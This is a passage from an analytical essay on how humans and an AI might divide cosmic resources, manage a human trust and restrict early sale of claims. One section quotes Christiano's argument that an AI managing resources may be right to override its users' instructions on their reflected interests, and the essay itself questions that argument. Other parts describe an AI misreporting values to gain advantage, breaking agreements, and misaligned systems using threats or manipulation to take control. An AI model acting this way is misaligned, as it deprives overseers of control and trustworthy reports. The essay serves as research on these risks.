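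### Setting aside a share

Goldstein and Salib would prefer to hold nothing back. They argue that clear, individual, medium-sized property rights tend to work best, even if the first party to arrive gets them. Common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to good use, and very small holdings make it expensive to assemble enough for a large project. Trade then moves resources to whoever values them most, regardless of who owned them first. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today.

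Trade may well put North and South to their most valued use, but the payment goes to the first owner, and humans who start with no share have nothing to sell. They would also have trouble bidding for a region if they had no idea what it was worth to them. So the argument about trade supports dividing part of the resource early, but it doesn't show that humans should leave the first division without a share.

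The safest share for a party with unknown tastes is half of every region. This works for any additive valuation, meaning one in which the value of a collection is just the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose someone gives region A from the earlier example a value of *a* and region B a value of *b*, where the two add up to 100, and suppose that each region is the same throughout. Half of A and half of B are then worth:

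*a*/2 + *b*/2 = (*a* + *b*)/2 = 50

This holds whatever *a* and *b* are, so nobody needs to know them, not even the person whose tastes they describe. With *n* parties, each would take 1/*n* of every region.

This certainty can reduce the total value the parties get, by an amount that depends on the humans' tastes. The AI values A at 80 and B at 20. If humans turn out to prefer B, at 90 to 10, then giving each side its favourite region produces 170 points in total, while equal halves produce only 100. If humans instead prefer A, at 90 to 10, equal halves waste very little, because no division that gives each side at least 50 can raise the total above about 106. Equal halves are therefore a good choice only when the parties probably want the same things.

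If a region is uneven and the AI knows better than humans where the valuable parts are, one remedy is to assign each star by coin toss. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, each side would almost certainly get half the stars, give or take about half a million. Each would also get roughly half of any common feature, including features nobody has thought of yet. But a coin toss can't divide something unique, such as the only planet with life on it, and it leaves each side's stars scattered among the other's.

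Some goods are also worth much more whole than in pieces. Suppose each side values an untouched galaxy at 100 but half of one at only 20, because its plans require the entire galaxy. Splitting the galaxy equally would give each side 20. A lottery for the whole galaxy would give each an average of 50, but the loser would get nothing. Holding the galaxy back until the parties know more, or until one can offer the other something in exchange, is more attractive here than it is for a good that loses no value when divided.

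The choice of an equal split also needs a defence. The example treats humans and the AI as two parties with equal claims, but MacAskill asks whether a fair division should count future people, past people or digital people, and whether some star systems should become nature reserves. If ten billion humans shared equally with a trillion digital minds, the humans would get about 1% of the total. Splitting the resources into physical halves solves the problem of unknown tastes only after somebody has decided who the parties are. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting work early on the legal framework for property claims in space, and deciding who the parties are may be the hardest part of that framework to settle in a hurry.

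### Why a reserve needs a right to swap

The parties could give the AI region A and reserve B for humans instead of splitting every region. Both could start using their regions immediately. Everyone is content if humans later find that they value B at 90, but if they value A at 90, their reserve is worth only 10 to them.

The humans could try to trade B for part of A, but they wouldn't get much. The AI values B at 20 and A at 80, so it will give at most a quarter of A for all of B. A quarter of A is worth 22.5 to the humans. To reach 50 they need five ninths of A, because 90 × 5/9 = 50. The AI would then hold B, worth 20 to it, and four ninths of A, worth about 35.6, for a total of about 55.6. By their own measures, the humans would have exactly half of the total value and the AI would have more than half. But once the AI owned A, it would never agree to this swap, since it would be giving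 up 80 points for 55.6. The parties therefore have to write the right to swap into the original division, before anyone knows whether humans will use it.

The terms should not depend on how strong humans say their preference is. Someone who values A at 90 needs five ninths of it to reach 50, but someone who values it at 60 needs five sixths. If the rule promised everyone 50 points, people who loved A would have a reason to pretend they only liked it. A simpler rule would let humans exchange half of B for half of A, which always gives them exactly 50 points without anyone having to measure anything. This leaves the AI slightly worse off, with 50 points instead of 55.6.

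The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea creates reserves in another way. A company or state that applies to mine the international seabed offers two areas of equal estimated commercial value. The International Seabed Authority, which manages the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, then reserves one of them for the Authority's own mining operation or for developing countries. The applicant knows the areas better than anyone, but it has a reason to offer two good ones because it doesn't know which it will keep.

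An AI could make the same kind of offer. It might put five eighths of A in one lot, and the rest of A with all of B in the other, so that the AI valued each lot at 50. A human trustee who knew only the two possibilities and their odds would choose the lot that contains B. That lot would be worth about 94 to humans if they turned out to want B, and about 44 if they turned out to want A. Its average value to them would be about 69, considerably better than equal halves.

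The weakness of this method is that the lots are equal only by the applicant's measure. Two areas of seabed with the same commercial value may differ greatly in what lives there. Likewise, lots that an AI values equally may differ greatly in what humans would one day care about. The AI could also gain by giving a dishonest estimate. If it offered A in one lot, and B with a tiny slice of A in the other, a trustee who looked only at averages would choose B and leave the AI with nearly all of A. Someone independent would have to check that the lots were equal.

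The table compares the results of each arrangement in the two-region example, assuming that delay destroys nothing and humans are equally likely to want A or B. The numbers are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Humans, if they want A | Humans, if they want B | Humans' average | AI's average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes A, humans take B | 10 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Half of each region to each side | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
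| AI makes two equal lots, trustee picks the one with B | 44 | 94 | 69 | 50 | 119 |
| Humans take B and may swap half of it for half of A | 50 | 90 | 70 | 65 | 135 |
| Humans take B and may swap it for five ninths of A | 50 | 90 | 70 | 68 | 138 |
| Hold everything, humans pick first | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 140 |

A reserve with a right to swap achieves nearly all of the total gain from holding everything, without leaving both regions idle. It also guarantees humans at least 50 points, which is the most they could claim if their fair share were half of everything.

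The right to swap is useful only if the AI keeps five ninths of A in a condition that humans could still want. If the AI has already turned all of A into computers by the time humans discover that they wanted it wild, that share will be worth little to them. In effect, the parties would be holding back B and more than half of A, although the AI could make light use of its part in the meantime.

### Releasing the resource in stages

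The staged plan in the AI 2040 space supplement would release one tenth of the resources now, another after a century and another after a thousand years. The critic who describes the plan gives no dates for the rest. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the sixth tenth would be released after a million years, the ninth after a billion and the last after ten billion.

This spacing suits someone who has no idea whether reflection will take centuries or a million years, because it releases part of the resource at every timescale in between. If humans work out what they want within 200 years, they will have divided only a fifth of the resource by then. If they need 100,000 years, they will have divided half.

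Early portions can also help people learn what they want. Goldstein and Salib, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, argue that much of the information in an economy is knowledge that people have but can't put into words. They reveal it when they have to choose among real goods at real prices. On a stronger version of the view, the information doesn't exist until they choose. If this is right, people who hold everything back and think about it may never find out whether they prefer A or B, and they would learn more from a small early release than from a thousand years of discussion.

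Such a trial can sacrifice little. Suppose the parties immediately divide a tenth of each region equally, and humans learn from living there which region they prefer. Humans then pick first from the remaining nine tenths. If delay destroys nothing, humans average 86 points and the AI 50, for a sum of 136. The sum would be four points higher if the parties held everything and humans somehow learned their preference anyway. But if humans learn nothing without a trial, holding everything gives them only 50 points on average, 36 fewer than they get with the trial.

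The later dates are harder to defend. By Ord's figures, about a fifth of the reachable galaxies would be out of reach after a billion years if nobody had set out for them. The schedule would still be holding back a tenth at ten billion years. The trustee would have to send probes to secure the remaining galaxies long before anyone knew who would own them, or release the most distant ones first.

The critic of AI 2040 proposes allocating space in stages by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now, and later generations would assign each further shell of the same thickness through some competition or civic process. Early mistakes would be small. The space within 10,000 light years has a thousand times the volume of the space within 1,000, so people could practise on the nearest shells and correct their rules before allocating much larger volumes. But reaching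 16.5 billion light years would take 16.5 million rounds. People would also have to wait longest to assign the most distant regions, which cosmic expansion will put out of reach first.

One way around this is to send the probes first and decide later. A probe that travels at 99% of the speed of light to a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, roughly the distance of Andromeda, arrives about 25,000 years after a radio message sent the same day. Humans could therefore launch the probe, debate for most of those 25,000 years, and still get their decision to the galaxy before the probe arrives. Forethought would have the AI on board each probe accept updated rules from legitimate authorities, who could presumably use the same channel to tell it who owns the galaxy. People get more time to decide the farther away a galaxy is, until the expansion of space becomes important. Near the edge of the affectable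 universe, a message that leaves too late never arrives. The method also depends on building a probe that will still take orders after two and a half million years. If that isn't possible, launching early amounts to dividing the galaxies early.

Every later round also needs a rule for who may take part. If each round gave everyone an equal share, a person who made nine copies of herself would get ten shares. The critic would count all the copies as one claimant, but it would be harder to know what to do about someone who raised a million children to share her aims. If the rounds were competitions instead, people who did well in the first could use their winnings to make themselves cleverer and then win the second. A fixed list of heirs would prevent both problems, but it would leave out everyone born after the list closed, which by year 1000 of the schedule might be nearly everyone.

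## Looking after the resource while it is held

The heirs of year 1000 may find that they have inherited very little, even if nobody has ever taken anything from the trust. Suppose humans and an AI each start with 50 units of productive resources. The trustee leaves the human units idle, while the AI reinvests its earnings and grows by 3% a year. After *t* years, the human share of the total is:

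50 / (50 + 50 × 1.03^*t*)

The humans' share is about 32% after 25 years and 5% after 100, when they still have their 50 units but the AI has about 960.

Management charges add to the loss. A trustee who takes 1% of an idle fund each year leaves about 37% of it after a century. The table gives the human share in a few illustrative cases when the AI's holding grows by 3%.

| What the human 50 units do | Human share after 25 years | After 100 years |
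|---|---|---|
| Sit idle | 32% | 5% |
| Sit idle, less a 1% yearly charge | 27% | 2% |
| Grow by 2% a year | 44% | 27% |
| Grow by 3%, less a 1% yearly charge | 44% | 27% |
| Grow by 3% a year | 50% | 50% |

Over a long holding period, even a gap of one percentage point in annual growth would shrink the trust's share to almost nothing. After a thousand years, a trust that grew by 2% a year while other holdings grew by 3% would have about one part in 17,000 of the total.

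Growth could also be much faster than 3%. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) tentatively estimates that physical capital might double about once a year after AI can do all human work, although it notes that most economists don't expect a big acceleration. At that rate, an idle trust's share would fall from 50% to 5% in a little over four years.

A falling share doesn't always matter. If the trust holds South, South still has the same number of stars however rich the owner of North becomes. But humans with 5% of all productive capacity would struggle to outbid the AI for anything they later found they wanted, and even more to stop it from taking South. They would also miss out on resources that nobody owns yet. Forethought points out that a country with a temporary lead would normally lose it once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up,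 but the lead could become permanent if the country had taken most of the solar system's energy while it was ahead. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes a billion times larger in about 700 years, so the contest for unowned resources could be over before a thousand-year reflection ends.

People who owned little capital have had some protection because, as Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, capital and labour have complemented each other. A third hammer is not much use to somebody with two hands, so when the rich accumulate hammers, the return on hammers falls and wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, this correction stops. Nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, and nearly everything eventually belongs to the people who were richest at the start, or to those among them who save the most and invest for the long run. A well-run trust could make humans one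 of these patient investors, but if it left the resource idle, they would have neither wages nor returns.

### Freezing all use

One remedy is to stop both parties from using anything, so that both shares stay at 50%. A freeze also protects things that are valuable because nobody has touched them, such as a planet where life is still evolving by itself, and the trustee doesn't have to guess which of them humans will care about.

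In exchange, both sides give up everything they could have produced with the resource, and the stars still burn through their fuel during the freeze. The freeze would also have to be very broad. In the example, the AI outgrew the humans by using its own 50 units, so protecting only the human units would not have helped. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, says such a pause would be hard to achieve because it has to halt military conflict and any economic development that could give someone an advantage later. He also expects political trouble, since a pause lowers the value of the activities it stops and the parties strongest in those activities lose the most. Somebody must also be able to enforce the freeze against an AI that would rather grow.

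Some things also need upkeep. If an asteroid is heading for the only living planet in South, a trustee who may not touch anything has to let it hit. A sensible freeze would allow repairs, but then the trustee has to decide what counts as a repair.

### Investing the human share

The trustee could instead invest the units held for humans and keep the returns in trust. If these holdings grow as fast as the AI's, humans keep half of everything and can later use it for whatever they turn out to want. This seems best if the resources are roughly interchangeable and the main uncertainty is how to use them.

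Keeping pace could be difficult, however. Trammell cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. Bigger funds could hire better managers and had access to more investments. The fastest-growing companies are also often private, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A trust that can't buy into the AI's best projects might grow by 2% while the AI's wealth grows by 3%. A trust could also fall behind by holding the wrong assets, such as a cheap house, which Trammell says contributes almost nothing to an economy of robots and computers.

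The human share might shrink even if both sides had equal technology. In a simple model that Forethought uses, growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because more output pays for more AI labour, which produces more output. An economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches Y₀/(1 − *k*Y₀*t*) after *t* years, where *k* is a constant. Suppose the AI starts with 51 units and the humans with 49, and the two don't trade. The human share falls to about 38% by the time the human holding has grown tenfold, and to about 18% by the time it has grown twentyfold. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can't hold for long, but it shows how a small lead could become a large one.

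Trade weakens this effect, because the parties then grow partly as one economy. Copying weakens it too, since a party that is behind can adopt inventions the leader had to work for. Forethought finds the copying argument fairly convincing and thinks a leader would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. A trustee could go further and exchange the human units for a half share in a joint business with the AI. Both holdings would then grow at the same rate, and the AI couldn't pull ahead by withholding technology. But humans would depend heavily on the AI to run the business and report its profits honestly.

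The greatest danger of investing is that it changes the resource the trustee is supposed to protect. To make South productive, the trustee might have to mine its planets and build computers around its stars. If humans then discover that they wanted South left wild, the trustee may be unable to restore it, however much the investment has earned.

The trustee can reduce this risk without reducing the humans' share much. If it leaves a twentieth of the human units untouched and invests the rest at 3%, humans still have about 49% of the total after a century. Choosing the twentieth is difficult, because a random sample would include plenty of ordinary stars but would probably miss the one living planet. The trustee would therefore need to do a thorough survey before building anything.

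### Allowing only reversible uses

A compromise is to let the AI or the trustee use South only in ways they could undo. For example, they might collect starlight with removable mirrors, and the AI could pay rent for its share of the light. This leaves the stars and planets in place and recovers some of what a freeze loses, since the light would otherwise go to waste. The trust also gets income to invest. But if the most profitable uses are permanent, humans will still fall behind, though more slowly than if their share sat idle.

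Even if a use can be undone, it might not be. The AI might agree to remove its mirrors and then refuse, or find that removal costs more than it expected. The trustee could ask for a deposit large enough to pay for removal.

Some uses are easy to undo physically but not morally. If the AI filled its removable computers with billions of contented digital minds, returning South to humans would mean moving them all or shutting them down. A trustee might therefore allow machines but no residents. Goods that are valuable because nobody has touched them are even harder to restore, because removing every mirror would not make South a place no one had ever entered. A short trial of a new kind of experience could also be irreversible if it changed people's tastes.

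Mixing the policies seems better than applying one to everything. The trustee could freeze whatever is rare or alive, invest what is common and easy to replace, and allow reversible uses where it isn't sure which kind it has. The humans would still need someone who can compete with the AI on their behalf.

### Letting AI systems compete while humans think

In 2021, Christiano proposed a way to do this, which he called decoupling deliberation from competition. By deliberation he means working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars. It pushes people to adopt whichever ideas spread best and to delegate to whichever AI is available first. If people can deliberate without that pressure, they can become who they want to be, and delegate only when they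 trust an AI's judgement more than their own.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the future and neither knows quite what they want. They could stop competing until they have worked it out, but that would mean stopping almost everything they do. If they competed first and thought later, years of competition would change them both. Christiano suggests that each of them hand the competition to an AI system, which makes money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Alice and Bob can then take their time deciding what they want before they tell their AI systems how to use what they have won.

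This works only if the AI systems serve their owners. If the systems that compete best pursue goals of their own, Alice has to build one to keep up with Bob, and she then competes with her own AI as well. In the case of North and South, humans would need a manager that could match the rival AI without having the same plans.

Christiano doesn't expect deliberation to look very futuristic. He imagines people who remain recognisably human, talk, raise children and change themselves slowly and carefully. He expects them to hand the decisions over to AI systems someday, but only once those systems no longer seem crazy.

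### When copying the rival fails

The proposal relies on an idea from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). The idea is that for any strategy an AI with its own goals could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if they can decide later how to use it. For example, if an AI buys mines because it wants to fill the universe with paperclips, a human trustee can buy mines too and save the profits until humans have decided what they want.

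The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both can't win. The researcher Jessica Taylor used similar reasoning to argue that humans who control 99% of resources should expect to keep 99% of the influence over the future. They could divide into 99 groups, each as capable as an AI with the remaining 1%, and by symmetry each group should do as well as the AI. This assumes that the total to be divided is fixed, so nobody can gain by threatening to destroy part of it.

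Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their owners want. If people can build clever systems but can't give them human aims, they can't copy what a clever rival does.

Humans are also vulnerable to attacks that may not affect an AI's goals. An AI that only aims to make paperclips can release an engineered plague, or threaten to, without setting back its plans, but a trustee acting for humans has to keep them alive because nobody else can decide what they want. An enemy can also take control without killing anyone. If the trustee's instructions are to do whatever Alice wants, somebody who changes what Alice wants can gain control of everything it manages.

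Other failures involve bargaining. A party with 1% of the world could threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. Those who hold the other 99% can't copy this threat, because they have far more to lose. Reckless parties can also use productive but dangerous methods that careful ones avoid. AI systems may be able to merge their goals more easily than humans can, if they can write those goals down precisely.

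Humans also want many things besides influence over the distant future. If an AI with 1% of resources spends them all on influence, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI could end up with nearly 10% of the influence. Even in a well-managed trust, if humans draw 1% of the invested fund each year to live on, their share falls to about 27% after a century, just as it would under a 1% charge.

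Christiano still treats the assumption as a good enough approximation to work with. He adds that a large human majority could stop a dangerous minority, so it wouldn't need to copy it. That is less reassuring here, because the humans have only half of the resources and will have less if they fall behind.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on these problems on the forum LessWrong, doubts that this kind of copying can work. In the comments on Christiano's post, he argued that an obedient manager will go along with its owner's mistakes and lose to a rival that plans better, partly because humans can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the owner's instruction would be something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which leaves the planning to the manager. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower wishes,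 such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes when arguing that the manager would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

Christiano answered that he meant what owners would prefer on reflection, and that the narrower systems were only components of a more capable one. His answer reintroduces the gap between informed and idealized preferences. Suppose the beneficiaries tell the manager to stop mining South, but the manager predicts that on reflection they would want it to continue. Christiano says that if a well-calibrated AI with a good understanding of humans decided not to follow its user's wishes, we should expect it to be right on average. He may be correct, but the beneficiaries would see only that the manager had stopped obeying them.

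### What still gets through to the humans

Christiano admits that competition would affect how people think even with perfect managers. Persuasion is the clearest case. Alice and Bob need to talk, because each has experience and arguments that the other lacks, but each also has a motive to mislead the other. Both may race to become cleverer so that they can manipulate each other, even though they would rather go slowly. They could think separately for a long time, but either might come back hostile, and the other would find that hard to detect. Christiano expects this to be messy and doesn't claim to have a clean answer.

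Alice and Bob might both agree to treat the loser generously while neither knows who will win. But if they negotiate slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, one of them may be far ahead before they reach an agreement, and would then have less reason to be generous. Christiano suggests a quick minimal agreement, such as both refusing to look at the results until they have negotiated a better one. A trust could do something similar by fixing the terms of the final division at the start.

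Christiano also worries about losing the pressure that competition puts on people to think and act carefully. Alice might never bother to think about what to do with her resources. Bob's community might reason so badly that it reaches insane conclusions, and careless Charlie might eventually build a dangerous AI. Today they would all tend to lose ground to more careful people. If AI managers protect everyone's wealth, all three could keep their full shares and waste them. Christiano would like to keep some gentler competition, such as countries competing to be pleasant places to live.

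Dai suggests that perhaps hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. He argues that modern standards of reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment largely because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match others' living standards. Without that pressure, these standards might drift at random, as clothing fashions do. He could easily imagine humanity losing more than half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that humanity would lose about 10% through mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% through harder ones. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would do little about most of the second.

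Competitive pressure saves only about 5% of the future's value by Christiano's numbers, but it could save much more by Dai's. If Dai is right, a trust that sheltered humans from competition might ruin the judgement they need to form informed preferences. Christiano saw little evidence that societies decline permanently. Dai conceded that direct evidence would be hard to find, but he pointed to signs of current decline that he had seen on both sides of American politics. This unresolved disagreement adds to the case for a small early release.

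Another commenter asked what would happen if spacecraft started leaving before people had finished thinking. Christiano estimated that each year of delay would lose about a billionth of all value, so he saw little reason to rush. His tentative best guess was that some people, perhaps many, would spend years or decades on Earth as biological humans deciding what to do with their shares. Quick agreements made beforehand would protect them from a huge competitive loss. A trust could likewise protect the human share first and leave decisions about its use for later.

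### What the trustee should record each year

A trustee who reported only that the 50 units were still there would be accurate, but the report would omit that the human share had fallen to 5%. The yearly record needs at least four entries.

1. **Quantity** is how much matter, energy and territory the trust holds, in physical units as well as money, since prices may change a great deal as the AI grows.
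2. **Quality** is the condition of the holding, including any damage and how much of it humans could still reach.
3. **Relative share** is the human part of everything that both parties control. The total has to include resources that the AI has claimed since the trust began, or the AI could grow without affecting the figure.
4. **Options lost** are the uses that are no longer possible, with the cause of each loss and whether the trustee could have prevented it.

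Suppose one trustee leaves South idle for 25 years while another invests it at 3%. The first reports 50 units, no damage, a 32% share and no lost options within South. The second reports 105 units and a 50% share, but also reports having mined six of South's seven untouched planets. Neither result is clearly better until humans know how much they care about untouched planets, and they couldn't see that choice if each trustee reported only a single total.

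The trustee should announce any irreversible use well before it begins, because recording it afterwards can't save anything. It should also keep a detailed survey of each place before anyone changes it. Later people might recognise an option in the survey that nobody could have listed earlier because nobody had thought of it, and ask for whatever remains.

Publishing the relative share could undermine Christiano's minimal agreement, which depends on the negotiators not knowing who is ahead. An independent auditor could keep the figure confidential and raise the alarm only if it fell below a floor both parties had agreed on at the start.

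## Deciding whether claims may be sold early

People can also shrink the human share by selling it. Suppose the trust gives each person a claim to part of South, which they can collect when the holding period ends. Few people can tell what their claims are worth, but an AI that has surveyed South offers to buy them. If the rules allow sales, the trustee could look after South perfectly for a thousand years and then hand all of it to the AI.

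### Selling to a buyer who knows more

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 1. Its average value is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9, so an owner who doesn't mind risk should be willing to sell for 11. If the buyer is equally ignorant, this is a fair bargain and the owner gains 0.1 on average.

The AI, however, knows which claims are valuable. It turns down the nine in ten that are worth 1 and buys the rest, which are worth 100, so the owner loses 89 on every completed sale. Someone who offers to sell to this buyer at 11 ends up with 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 on average, but would have 10.9 by refusing to sell. The owner correctly calculated the value of the average claim, but should have compared the price with the value of the claims that the AI would buy. Raising the price to 50 doesn't solve the problem, because the AI still buys only the claims worth 100 and the owner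 loses 50 on each.

Competition between buyers could protect an owner who doesn't know what a claim is worth. If two AI systems know its value and bid against each other, they will push the price close to 100 for a valuable claim and close to 1 for a poor one. The owner then gets nearly full value without learning anything about South. This fails if there is only one informed buyer, or if the buyers agree not to compete.

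An auction also shows only what South is worth to the bidders. If the AI systems would pay at most 20 for a valley that its owner would one day have valued at 100, the owner gets 20 at best. So competition protects people who don't know the market value of their claims much more than it protects people who don't yet know their own tastes.

*On Owning Galaxies* criticises the belief that property rights will survive superintelligence and that people will be able to trade AI company shares for galaxies. Anyone who doubts that their claim will be worth anything has a reason to sell it early, while a buyer will still pay. But an AI that planned to ignore human claims would have little reason to buy them, so an AI's offer to buy is some evidence that it expects to honour them, unless it would simply rather pay than fight.

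### The dispute over AI 2040

The epilogue to AI 2040 would distribute claims to space widely and let people sell them freely. The project's space supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it describes even this as somewhat paternalistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the project moved the space material out of the main scenario because it worried that discussing which type of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

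*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues for a permanent ban on selling the resources that determine how long people live. Everyone would receive a share of space that they could not transfer, even indirectly by borrowing against it or leasing it for a thousand years. The ban is mainly meant to stop people who were already rich when advanced AI arrived from using their wealth on Earth to buy everyone else's galaxies. The paper treats galaxies as fuel for longer lives, so people with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than people with a thousand.

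The critic also thinks that free sale would do harm long before anyone reached a galaxy. If money on Earth can later buy space, people have a reason to make as much money as they can now, by taking reckless risks or fighting safety measures that would delay their profits. A ban on sales would remove much of that incentive. One commenter on the essay adds that inequality tends to grow once it passes a certain point, because the rich can pay for laws that favour them.

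None of these arguments depends on sellers being ignorant, and this affects how long a ban should last. A ban meant to protect people who don't know what they own should end when they find out. But knowledge wouldn't necessarily prevent a few buyers from becoming too powerful, because well-informed people might still sell. Each seller could correctly reason that one claim out of ten billion makes no difference to who controls the universe. A temporary ban is therefore acceptable to a designer who wants to prevent ignorant sales, but not to the critic.

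### The case for letting people sell

Some owners may have no use for a galaxy. They might want to live near Earth among people they know, and would happily exchange their part of South for a house by the sea. If the AI has a good use for that part, a sale benefits both of them. A ban would leave the owner with something they don't want and override the decision of an adult who may fully understand the risks.

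The critic replies that the law already stops people from selling their futures, since nobody may sell themselves into slavery. This comparison seems too strong, because a slave loses control over almost every later decision, whereas someone who sells half a galaxy may still have more resources than anyone alive today. Most societies also let people trade some expected years of life for money, within limits, by taking dangerous jobs for higher pay.

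The critic also doubts that the shares would sit unused for long, because nearly everyone could find a use for one, such as mining it and sending the output home. That could work for nearby stars, but a shipment from a galaxy a billion light years away would take more than a billion years to arrive, so an owner who wants to stay on Earth would get little from it.

How much the two sides gain from a sale depends on when it happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the same claim would be worth 20 to the AI whatever the owner later wants. The owner still has a 10% chance of coming to value it at 100 and otherwise values it at 1. The AI will now buy every claim offered at 11, so it no longer picks out the best ones. The table shows the average results if delay destroys nothing and the owner eventually learns what the claim is worth to them.

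| Rule | Owner | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale, ever | 10.9 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Sell now for 11 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Sell half now for 5.5, decide later about the rest | 15.45 | 8.55 | 24 |
| Wait, then sell for 11 if the claim is worth only 1 to the owner | 19.9 | 8.1 | 28 |

A permanent ban gives the lowest total, because it prevents the 90% of sales that would help both sides. Waiting gives the highest total, and the owner does better by waiting than by selling at once unless delay destroys more than about 45% of the value. So mutual gain is a good argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one for immediate sale.

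### What past cases can teach

The critic cites Russia's voucher privatization, which began in 1992, as a warning. Ordinary Russians received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of what the state had distributed. The episode shows that giving everyone an equal claim at the start doesn't keep ownership equal if people can sell straight away.

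It is harder to tell from this episode why people sold. They may not have known what the companies were worth, or they may have known and needed the money for food. A disclosure rule might help in the first case but not in the second. A low price also doesn't prove that a seller made a mistake. Someone who sells a claim with a 10% chance of being worth 100 for 11 has made a reasonable choice, even if the claim turns out to be worth 100. The episode doesn't show that people would have been better off with shares they could never sell either, because shares in a failing company can be worthless.

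Hunger should be less of a reason to sell claims early in the AI 2040 scenario. Astral Codex Ten reports that the scenario includes a yearly payment to every citizen, which rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. People with that income wouldn't have to sell their claims to galaxies to pay for food or housing, so a ban on sales would do them less harm.

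Galaxies could still be cheap if everybody sold at once, even if every seller were rich and well informed. Suppose buyers can spend a tenth of the world's wealth on claims, and all ten billion people offer theirs. Each seller then gets a tenth of the average person's wealth, however much a galaxy is worth. The price would be higher if most people kept their claims, and many might, since even a mild interest in owning a galaxy could outweigh such a small payment. A plan that let everyone start selling at the same time would encourage sales at the lowest prices.

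There are also working bans on sale. The critic points to American rules against transferring Social Security benefits and most pension rights, to bans on selling organs, and to spendthrift clauses, which prevent a trust's beneficiary from selling or pledging payments before receiving them. A grandmother might include such a clause because she expects her grandson to sell his inheritance at nineteen to buy a car.

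These rules show that the law can stop people from selling a claim without abolishing the claim. But a pensioner knows roughly what next month's payment will buy and can spend it freely once it arrives, whereas the critic's ban would permanently cover the galaxy itself. A rule closer to the pension rules would stop people from selling their right to South but let them do as they liked with any income it produced.

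### Restrictions on sale and the ways round them

People could get around even a permanent ban on sales. If owners may mine their shares and sell the output, as the critic suggests, a buyer could pay today for everything a share will ever produce. Or the owner could hire the AI as manager for a fee of 99% of the income, which would give it nearly all the benefits of ownership while a human remained the registered owner. To prevent this, a ban would have to limit management fees and the length of supply contracts as well as sales. It would also stop people from combining their claims for a large project, unless they could pool them in an organisation that they controlled and could leave.

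A waiting period gives people time to learn and then lets them decide. An AI could get around it by paying now for the owner's promise to transfer the claim on the first day the law allows. Courts could refuse to enforce promises made during the waiting period, which would make buyers reluctant to pay in advance because the owner could keep both the money and the claim. But this protection depends on courts that can resist the buyer, and it doesn't stop someone from lending money to people who will have only their claims to repay it with when the period ends.

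The length of the ban is a guess too. If it ends after a century and people still don't know what they want, they will face the same informed buyer as before. The law could instead keep the ban until most claim holders vote to end it. But the AI might then offer to pay more for claims if the ban is voted down, and people who badly want to sell could be prevented from doing so because too few other holders want to.

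A lease gives the owner some income now and returns the property later, but a long lease is close to a sale. If a property earns the same amount every year and people discount future income at 3% a year, a 100-year lease accounts for about 95% of its present value, and a 30-year lease for about 59%. Banning thousand-year leases would therefore still let people give up almost all of a property's value. Short leases protect owners better, provided that owners can't agree in advance to renew them and tenants can't use up what makes the property valuable. Short leases suit nearby stars, but nobody would pay for a 30-year lease on a galaxy that no probe can reach for a billion years.

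A buy-back right lets the AI use the claim at once without making the owner's choice final. In the example from the table, an owner who sells for 11 and can later buy the claim back for 11 averages 19.9, the same as an owner who waits. The AI averages 8.1, plus whatever it earns in the meantime. This looks better than a waiting period for both sides, as long as the AI doesn't change the property in ways the owner would regret.

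If the repurchase price starts at 11 and rises by 3% a year, it passes 100 after about 75 years, and the right to repurchase becomes worthless unless the claim has also become more valuable. A fixed price is safer for owners, but some will have spent the money by the time they want to buy the claim back. The AI could also charge owners for improvements they didn't want. For example, if it covered a planet with computers, an owner who wanted the planet wild might have to pay for the computers to undo the sale. The contract should let owners refuse to pay for changes they never approved.

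Leases and buy-back rights both require someone to return property that may be very far away. Forethought argues that enforcement across such distances has to prevent violations, because nobody can punish them afterwards. The AI enforcer that Forethought would put on every probe would therefore also need to detect when a lease ended and make the tenant leave. Without it, the holder of a buy-back right might have no way to reclaim a distant region.

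Letting people sell only part of a claim limits the damage without forbidding trade. In the first example, someone who can sell only half a claim loses 44.5 to the informed buyer instead of 89, and still has the other half if the claim turns out to be valuable. The limit has to apply to the original claim. If people may sell up to half of whatever they currently own, seven sales can leave them with less than 1% of the original. A limit that protects each person may still be too loose for humanity as a whole. If humans begin with half of everything, the AI holds the rest, and each person sells half of their share to the AI, the AI ends up with 75%.

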